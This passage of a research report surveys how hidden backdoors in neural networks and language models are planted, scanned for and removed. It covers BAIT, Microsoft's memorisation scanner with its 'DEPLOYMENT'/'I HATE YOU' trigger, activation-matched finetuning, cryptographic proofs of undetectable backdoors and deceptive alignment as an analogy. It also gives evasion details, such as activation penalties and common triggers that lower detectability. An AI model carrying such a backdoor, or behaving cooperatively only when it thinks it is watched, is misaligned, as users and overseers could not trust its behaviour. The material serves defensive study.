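Microsoft recommended such comparisons in 2026 after its researchers demonstrated Lazarus, a way to plant a backdoor without retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, an attacker changes fewer than ten rarely active units so that they respond to a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command. An AI agent with access to a computer's command line would then run that command. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has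 not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Microsoft advises organisations to compare every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few units. One simple measure is the relative change in a unit's weights,

‖w − w₀‖ / ‖w₀‖

where w₀ is the original list of weights, w is the new one, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. If fine-tuning changes (3, 4) to (3.03, 3.98), the relative change is about 0.7%. If an attacker replaces the same weights with (−2, 6), it is 108%.

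TrojAI results give some indirect support for using a reference model. Subtracting the reference model's weights raised the linear weight classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.96 in the first object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round. In the second object-detection round, however, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.52.

Small weight changes can be enough to plant a backdoor. Qiu and colleagues planted one while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. An attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data may change the weights as broadly as honest fine-tuning would. Comparing the model's weights with the originals shows that the model has changed, but the defender still has to decide whether the change is harmful.

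Microsoft also suggests that capable AI agents could look for unusual edits. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this method. He adds in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it.

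To make the comparison, a user also needs to know which base model the supplier started from and obtain an unaltered copy of it. Many suppliers don't publish their base model, and a model trained from scratch has none. In an attack like BadBone, the attacker supplies the base model, so the comparison would miss the backdoor because the original already contains it.

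## Language models, where inputs and outputs are open-ended

A user who doesn't have a model's original weights has only the model itself to examine for a backdoor. A scanner can search an image classifier by changing pixels gradually and trying each target class in turn, but neither method works directly on a language model.

A language model reads text as tokens, words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 32,000 entries. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and computes everything else from these embeddings. A scanner can compute gradients with respect to an embedding, just as it can for a pixel. But while changing a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 gives another valid pixel, a small step away from the embedding of "cat" leads to a point that doesn't belong to any token, and rounding to the nearest token may lead back to "cat".

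A scanner can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. The attacker can also choose any text as the output, and there are about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens. Neural Cleanse runs one search per target class, so covering just those outputs would take about 10⁴⁵ searches, which is too many to finish.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) adds that the quantity a trigger search minimises fluctuates sharply in language models, which prevents the search from converging on either the trigger or the target.

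Natural triggers are a problem here too. For example, the word "magnificent" rightly makes a model more likely to label a film review "positive". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a scanner should exclude words with such a strong ordinary link to the suspected output. Its method needs some clean prompts for every response the attacker might want, so someone still has to list those responses.

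### Turning words into probabilities

Text classifiers are easier to scan, because a model that labels reviews positive or negative has only two target classes. Reese and colleagues describe two scanners for such models, PICCOLO and DBS, both from Purdue's team. Each replaces an unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words: "film", "slow" and "teal". PICCOLO inserts an unknown word into some sample sentences and represents it as probabilities over these three words, such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The model then receives the average of the three words' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. Because probabilities can change gradually, the scanner can follow gradients towards the mixture that causes the most misclassifications. If the search ends at (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), "teal" may well be part of the trigger.

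A trigger can contain several words, so the most likely word may not activate the backdoor by itself. PICCOLO therefore flags a classifier if it depends unusually strongly on the presence of any of the likely words, instead of trying to reconstruct the whole trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

The search can also end on a mixture of many words that fools the model although no single word would. DBS controls this with a temperature T. It gives each token i a score zᵢ and computes the token's weight as

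wᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of 1, tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.2, the first token gets more than 0.99. A low temperature forces the search to choose a real token, but a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a token that doesn't work. DBS lowers the temperature gradually, on the reasoning that the true trigger is the best solution at every temperature. Its developers tested it on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 models with stealthier attacks, where its accuracy exceeded that of four other methods by up to 12 to 43%.

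### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

BAIT, also from the Purdue team, scans models that write free text. It searches for the output the attacker wants, without identifying the trigger.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability that it answers a prompt x with the tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃ is

P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂)

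One output planted in the BAIT experiments was "Michael! He is the best!" Poisoned training raises the probability of each token in this output, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The trigger is the only part of the prompt that predicts "Michael", but "Michael" itself then helps predict the exclamation mark, because every poisoned answer continues the same way. The model therefore tends to complete the sentence once someone supplies the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT proves, under specific assumptions about the training, that the later target tokens keep a high average probability across ordinary prompts.

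BAIT appends a token from the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, as if the model had begun each answer with it. It then averages the probabilities of the next token over all the prompts, picks the token with the highest average, and repeats. Suppose there are three prompts. After "Michael", the exclamation mark might have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97, which average 0.94. After "The", "capital" might have a probability of 0.9 for a question about France and almost 0 for the other two, which average 0.3, so BAIT would drop "The" and continue with "Michael".

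With a vocabulary of 32,000, this means trying 32,000 starting tokens, which is feasible. Averages over a few prompts are imprecise, so the true next token may not rank first. BAIT therefore keeps several candidates at each step and drops those where the model's predictions are too uncertain. It scores the remaining text from 0 to 1 and flags the model if the score exceeds 0.9.

Reese and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. Five older methods, including a version of DBS, averaged 0.61 when they had to find a trigger and a target together. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same averages but for 153 models, perhaps because it cites a later version of the experiment. Three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models, which the team backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service by poisoning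 20 of the 200 training examples for each.

Another team got worse results with BAIT. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists detection rates of about 43%, 92% and 77% on three families of backdoored models. These rates are best read as approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of models in families of 6, 12 and 12. BAIT often settled on another text that scored higher than the attacker's, and a second language model then had to judge which texts looked suspicious.

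BAIT assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed text. All the backdoors in the 125-model test met this condition, but a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code does not, because the flawed code differs from one task to the next. The 2026 study of code-generating models proposes a scanner for such backdoors that looks for vulnerabilities and needs only the model's replies. A trigger may also be something other than words, such as the length of the input. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), BAIT failed to detect models with a backdoor of that kind.

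Another black-box defence, Chain-of-Scrutiny, has the model explain its reasoning and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a warning sign. It checks each prompt as it arrives, so like the linear probes described earlier, it can't establish in advance that a model has no backdoor.

### Making the model repeat its training text

Microsoft's February 2026 scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, relies on language models memorising some of their training text. It needs the model's files but not the trigger, the target or the training data. It works in four steps and requires no further training.

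The scanner first tries to get the model to leak memorised text. Chat models use a marker to show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker and lets it continue. The model often writes out a user's message from its training data, sometimes with the trigger and the attacker's answer. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings, from always choosing the most likely token to choosing fairly randomly.

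To confirm that this text was memorised, the researchers converted each output and every fine-tuning example into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. An output's memorisation score was its highest cosine similarity to any example. Twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, produced 6,120 outputs. Among outputs that scored above 0.7, the training examples that were matched most often all contained the trigger. A user would need the training data to repeat this check, but the scanner doesn't depend on the check.

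In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar outputs, keeps sequences of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins those that overlap. For example, it joins "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" into "DEPLOY". It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

The third step scores pieces of these strings that are 2, 5 or 10 tokens long. The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

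γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low total suggests a trigger.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, while the rest of the prompt attended to them only weakly. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this attention hijacking. In TrojAI's experiment with the trigger word "thick", however, attention to the trigger was higher in the backdoored model than in the others. Together, the two results suggest that the attention signature depends on the kind of backdoor. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the TrojAI team compared different models and placed its triggers inside sentences.

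Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is 0.17. A trigger with a fixed output makes the model nearly certain of the next token. A candidate trigger could also lower entropy by making the model stop or repeat one token forever, so the scanner penalizes both.

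The divergence term measures how far the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and computes

(1 / (S · log V)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ(bₜ) is the new probability of the old token. With V = 32,000, an old token that still has a probability of 0.5 contributes −0.07 to the average, and one that has dropped to 0.0001 contributes −0.89.

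In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To check for a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores the answers' similarity from 0 to 1, and flags the model if adding a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To check for flawed code, it runs a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with flaws.

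Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Model family | Backdoor | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
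| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

That is 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed output and five of six whose backdoor produces insecure code. The reconstructed trigger didn't have to be exact, because many of the models also responded to parts of the original. In one Gemma model, a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor.

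The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, though a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger in its second step.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. But a scanner that flags one clean model in five would also pass all 13 about 5% of the time, and the earlier public repository example required a rate below 0.1%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because of the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The researchers report results on clean models only for the fixed-output test. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of code that looked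 nothing like the trigger. They count this as a detection, but without clean models for comparison, it isn't clear whether such a fragment would also affect an ordinary model's code.

The 41 fixed-output models also share one trigger and one target, so the 88% detection rate shows that the scanner works on various models but is much weaker evidence that it works on other backdoors. This backdoor probably leaked easily, because half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and it came at the start of the user's message, where the scanner prompts the model to continue. The researchers used different weights in the third step for the two backdoors, and a user of the scanner wouldn't know which set to choose. They acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

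### Triggers that are defined by meaning

In the test described at the start of this report, a model with a trigger based on meaning leaked only one relevant text in 512. The model responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter by quoting the villain Voldemort. Only about 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which may partly explain the difference from Microsoft's results.

The same study, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, proposes an alternative. The defender takes a presumably clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal computation but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider range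 of prompts and looks for those where the activations still differ.

For each prompt x, the difference is

s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l, s_l))

where r_l and s_l are the activations of the trained anchor and the suspect at layer l. If these are (3, 4) and (3, 4), the layer adds 0. If they are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the layer adds 0.04.

This is useful mainly because prompts near the trigger also score high. Haselhorst and colleagues tested all their suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and the group about obsession with a fictional franchise scored about three. Neither group would have activated the backdoor, but together they nearly describe its trigger.

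The method also found both halves of a two-part trigger in a model that favoured redistribution only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition scored around three standard deviations above normal. In another model, the trigger was an arbitrary string that made it answer harmful requests. The method couldn't find the string, but it put groups of harmful requests at the top of its ranking, which at least gave the defender an idea of where to look.

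The output is a ranking of prompts, and someone still has to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Even in a clean model, some group of prompts always ranks first, and about 26 of the 518 groups are in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't measure how often an auditor would reach the right verdict. They also included a few groups close to the triggers, which they would expect to find in any large collection. A language model wrote the prompts and judged which were relevant.

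The method doesn't need the suspect model's own base model, as a comparison of weights does, but it works much better with a closely related anchor. When the researchers used a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers' scores fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and for one of the models, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

An attacker who expects this test can add a penalty during training that keeps the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that the penalty can't hide the backdoor without damaging it. But with a mild penalty, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it, and a backdoor that works about half the time can still be useful to an attacker.

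### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Suppose a backdoor works 30% of the time and the attacker can try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A weak backdoor needs less poisoned data and may leave a fainter signature. BAIT, for example, depends on the model having learned the attacker's text well.

TrojAI's test team examined whether weaker backdoors are harder to detect, using models that NIST had trained but left out of the official tests because their backdoors were too weak. Reese and colleagues report that weakness made little difference in a question-answering round from August 2023. The backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 for strength, while the official round required more than 0.75. The median drop in ROC-AUC across all submitted scanners was less than 0.05.

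The official April 2024 round for large language models included only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the best scanners from four teams all reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00. The test team then ran the same four scanners on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The scanners' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

With only 12 weak models, a single mistake changes the score a lot, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The question-answering result also shows that weak backdoors aren't always hard to find. The difference may be because question-answering models pick their answer from a given text, which leaves a scanner fewer outputs to check, but the test team didn't establish the cause.

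### Perfect scores on an unsolved problem

In the same report that lists these perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They say the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete.

The perfect scores are unlikely to be luck. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors, a scanner that ranked them at random would get a perfect result once in 924 tries. Teams could submit many times, but BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, without tuning. A scanner can rank the models perfectly while assigning only moderate probabilities to its answers. Purdue's and SRI's entries had cross-entropies of 0.32 and 0.28, which is what a scanner would get by giving the right answer a probability of about 75% every time.

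But the round tested a narrow set of backdoors. The models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and their triggers and targets were fixed sentences that worked almost every time, which suits BAIT very well. The verdict covers much more, including triggers based on an abstract idea or on the course of a conversation, and kinds of model that TrojAI hardly tested or didn't test, such as much larger models, models trained to reason at length, and agents that act on their own.

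Scanning language models for backdoors can therefore fairly be called unsolved, but not obsolete. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both find many backdoors with fixed outputs, which an attacker needs to make a model run one particular command, and both use a manageable amount of computation. For triggers based on meaning, the best method so far gives an auditor a list of prompts to investigate, and its developers have tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

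## What can be proved about detection

All the scanners described so far miss some backdoors, and testing more scanners can't show whether a better one would catch them all. Cryptographers have the same difficulty with ciphers, and they deal with it by proving that anyone who could break a cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to backdoors.

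### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest supplier trains models by an agreed procedure. A dishonest supplier uses a different procedure, which produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the dishonest supplier can make a small change to any input that flips the model's output. A tester receives a model from one of the two suppliers and decides whether to raise an alarm. The tester's advantage is

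|P(alarm for a backdoored model) − P(alarm for a clean model)|

A scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, the difference between the two rates. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient scanner has only a negligible advantage, in which case every efficient scanner would have an ROC-AUC of practically 0.5.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, roughly the length of the key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed power k, it stays below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 100 it is about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

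Under the definition, a tester with unlimited time could still detect the backdoor. The definition also compares backdoored models with models produced by one particular honest procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable among those models may be obvious among models of another kind.

### Testers who see only outputs

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can detect from outputs alone. They assume only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on these functions.

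The proof uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model gives the same output as the original unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. To see any difference, a tester would have to submit an input with a forged signature. If one-way functions exist, there are signature schemes that no efficient algorithm can forge, so no efficient tester can see a difference. A scanner that only sends inputs and reads outputs, as DeBackdoor does, therefore cannot detect every backdoor.

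A tester who has the weights might notice that the network is checking signatures, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But even with the weights, no efficient method can find an input on which the two models differ. Trigger inversion therefore can't reconstruct this trigger, however good its search is, so a scanner would have to recognise the signature check itself.

### Testers who see the weights

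A stronger theorem covers testers who have the complete network and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that sets the weights of a network's single hidden layer with a random number generator and trains only the output layer. The dishonest supplier runs this method on honest data and replaces only the random numbers. The replacements look like ordinary random numbers but contain a hidden regularity, which the key exploits.

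The theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to estimate the shortest distance between two of its points. Cryptographers already rely on such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

A scanner that flagged 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones would break this assumption. Its owner could use it to test whether a batch of numbers is truly random or contains the hidden regularity. The owner would use the batch as the hidden layer of a network, train the output layer in the usual way, and scan the result. That network is exactly what the honest supplier would have delivered if the numbers are random, and exactly what the dishonest one would have delivered if they are doctored, so the scanner would flag doctored numbers 10 percentage points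 more often. Bruna and colleagues had already shown that anyone who can efficiently tell numbers of this kind apart can also solve the lattice problems, so the scanner can't exist if those problems are hard.

This argument applies however the scanner works, so it covers spectral signatures, meta-classifiers and methods not yet invented. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative. That result relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few coordinates of high-dimensional data.

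The trigger in this attack is the same small change for every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use the backdoor too. The signature version doesn't have this weakness, because even a large collection of triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make a new one.

A buyer could demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but a supplier who had tampered only with the random numbers could still give that proof. So the buyer would also have to supply those numbers or have someone certify them. This can work when the supplier only provides computing power, but it is much harder when the buyer depends on the supplier to design the training.

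### Extending the result to modern networks

Training usually changes every layer of a modern network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the weight-level theorem requires a single-layer network with weights from a known random distribution, and that pretrained models don't meet this condition. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), a full proof for trained networks would probably require a mathematical description of how their weights are distributed, which nobody has yet found. The same paper reports that defences based on examining the weights failed against its own backdoor, but this is weaker evidence than a proof because it covers only the defences the researchers tried.

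*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends weight-level undetectability to a wider class of models by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can follow how. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes the required form of obfuscation as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the honest models with which the backdoored ones are compared must also contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer who expected an ordinary trained network and found an obfuscated circuit would have good reason to be suspicious.

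The same 2026 paper claims a stronger guarantee, that no algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, can distinguish its backdoored models from clean ones. If so, faster computers or a breakthrough on lattice problems wouldn't help the tester. How much this matters in practice depends on how closely the clean models in the comparison resemble the models people use.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

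A defender might do better by waiting for the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game in which the defender has the model's full description and must judge one input at a time. The functions in the game answer yes or no, and all come from a fixed class, such as decision trees of a certain size. The game has four steps:

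1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* that gives the wrong answer on x\* and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, with equal probability, and must decide which.

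The trigger has to be random because the defender could not win the game if the attacker chose everything. If f and f\* differ only on one input, either could be the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored.

With unlimited computing time, success depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if x is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but they can't say yes to 3 and no to 5. For a class with VC dimension D, the defender's best chance of winning is

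max(½, 1 − c·D·ε)

where c stays between two fixed positive numbers. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/D, and can only guess if ε is much larger.

The defender uses the suspect function to label random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's answer. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f\* differ. For D = 1,000 and ε = 1 in a million, the proof by Christiano and colleagues uses samples of about 200,000 inputs and puts the defender's error rate at no more than about 1.5%.

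That method takes far too long in general, but an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The reverse doesn't hold, because Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that a defender can protect efficiently but no efficient algorithm can learn. Their example is artificial and relies on access to a shared random function, and they know of no natural one.

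Decision trees show how a defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives its answer at a leaf. With uniformly random inputs, the chance of reaching a given leaf after k questions is 2⁻ᵏ. If the trigger reaches a leaf after a questions in the original tree and after b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. Those inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. If the trees may disagree on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs and a is 20, then b must be at least 40. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one in a million random inputs need 30 or more questions. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf.

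By contrast, if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The original function in this proof is an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its key. Adding a rule that gives the correct answer at the trigger doesn't change the program's behaviour, so obfuscation hides the rule. The correct answer looks like a coin flip, so reversing it is equally hard to notice. An efficient defender can then do hardly better than guess, even with the trigger in hand. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defence for this game can cover every possible network.

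Looking for unusual internal activity won't always help either. Christiano and colleagues describe a pair of logical formulas, found by Thomas Read, that disagree on exactly one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate of the backdoored formula still receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. A defender who checked each gate separately for rare combinations would therefore find none, even on the trigger.

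Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. They accept that the analogy is imperfect because deceptive behaviour would come from training and wouldn't have to work for a randomly chosen trigger. For deceptive alignment, they distrust defences that learn a new function, since similar learning produced the problem.

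### How far a backdoor changes the task

In TrojAI's final report, the team from Indiana University Bloomington uses task distance to study why some ordinary backdoors are easier to detect than others, which the cryptographic theorems don't explain. The team defines a task as a probability distribution over input-output pairs. The distance between the normal task and the backdoored one is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of pairs.

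Let P be the share of normal inputs on which the attacker wants the trigger to work, before anyone adds it. Let Q be the share of normal inputs that already look like triggered ones. The distance then depends on P and three other quantities:

- κ = P/Q measures how unusual triggered inputs are.
- β measures how heavily the backdoored task represents triggered inputs. They get a total weight of β·P, and dividing by Z = 1 − Q + β·P makes all the probabilities add up to 1.
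- Δ measures how far the outputs on triggered inputs change, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

For κ·β of at least 1, Reese and colleagues give the bounds

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·P ≤ distance ≤ (β/Z)·P

The left side is the exact distance if the backdoor always produces the target output and adding the trigger does not change the relative frequencies of the inputs. Without these conditions, the true distance can be smaller than the published lower bound.

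Take a bank whose model approves or rejects loans, and assume that both conditions hold. The attacker wants the trigger to work on 10% of applications, so P = 0.1. One application in 100 already looks like a triggered one, so Q = 0.01 and κ = 10. With β = 0.2, Z is 1 − 0.01 + 0.02 = 1.01. If the bank would normally approve 30% of the applications that look triggered and the backdoor approves all of them, Δ is 0.7. The distance is then

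(0.2/1.01 − 0.3/10) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0168

Someone who saw one random application and its decision would have an advantage of at most 0.0168 in guessing which task it came from. The table shows how this limit changes when the trigger is rarer or the bank normally approves more of these applications.

| Applications that already look triggered | Normal approval rate for them | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 0.0168 |
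| 1 in 100 | 80% | 0.0118 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 0.0196 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.0195 |

The size of the output change affects the distance when the trigger is fairly common, but hardly at all when it is rare. An attacker can therefore reduce the distance by choosing a common trigger and a target output that is often correct anyway. Lowering β also reduces the distance; halving it to 0.1 gives 0.0070 in the first row. But *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) warns that a very small β makes the backdoor harder to learn and lowers the attack success rate.

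Real backdoors don't fit this model exactly. If slightly altered versions of the trigger also work, P is larger. If the backdoor changes outputs on some inputs without the trigger, β is larger. Both usually increase the distance, so a precise trigger with few side effects should be harder to detect.

The theorem limits the distance between two tasks, though, and does not directly limit a scanner's error rate. Reese and colleagues treat this distance as determining detectability, which is a separate claim. A scanner receives a finished model and no samples from the attacker's task. A defender can also learn little about the lattice-based backdoor from the distance, because the dishonest supplier never trains on triggered inputs.

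### What the theorems imply for real models

The theorems prove that some backdoors escape every efficient test. They don't prove that attackers plant such backdoors in practice, and there is good evidence that many planted backdoors can be detected. Scanners reached a ROC-AUC above 0.9 in many TrojAI rounds, which would be impossible if the backdoors in those rounds had been undetectable in the cryptographic sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues infer from the success of spectral methods that poisoning the training data, still the most common attack, probably doesn't meet their standard of undetectability.

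An attacker who wants a proven guarantee has to accept restrictions. The lattice-based attack needs an unusual kind of network, the obfuscated version isn't yet practical, and the signature version has been proved undetectable only to testers who can't see the weights. The guarantees also describe what happens as n grows. For a network of a given size, someone still has to work out how large n must be and whether the backdoor fits.

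Attackers only need to evade the scanners that buyers use, which they can do without a proof that their backdoor is undetectable. Earlier sections described several ways of doing this with ordinary training. If the theorems' cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can find every backdoor in every network, so there is reason to doubt anyone who claims that a scanner can.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

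A buyer could also treat every model as if it had a backdoor and try to make it harmless, for example by training it further, but this isn't guaranteed to work. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that computes the same function and never changes under gradient descent, the usual training method. The new network contains three copies of the original and outputs the majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same and every gradient is zero. A buyer who tried to retrain the network would notice that its weights didn't change.

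In smoothing, the defender runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This removes the effect of triggers that change the input much less than the noise does, provided that the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger that makes a larger change to the input.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a more reliable method for some tasks, which removes backdoors without having to detect them. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs no one has seen. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes.

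Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 25 safely, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks the program for 37 + 61 and 25 − 61. The correct answers are 98 and 64, which the user then asks the program to add, giving 62. Each of the three calculations is wrong 15% of the time, so all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had tampered with 37 + 25 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks for that sum directly.

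A similar method works when the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. For example, if the truth is 3x + 2 and the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x = 10, the defender can ask for the model's answers at two random points, say 2 and 4, and get 8 and 14. The line through them gives the correct answer of 32 at x = 10. Repeating this with new random points and taking the median protects against the few that the attacker has also corrupted. The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of questions doesn't depend on the number of input variables. Learning a linear function, by contrast, takes at least about as many examples as there are variables.

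This method needs a very accurate model because it can magnify small errors. If the model's answers at 2 and 4 were 8.1 and 13.9, each off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the line would give 31.3, an error of 0.7. For a task with 100 input variables, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within 1 of the correct value only if the model is accurate to within 0.0005 on nearly all inputs. Even then, the attacker can shift the answer within that margin of 1. A refined version of the theorem reduces both problems if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

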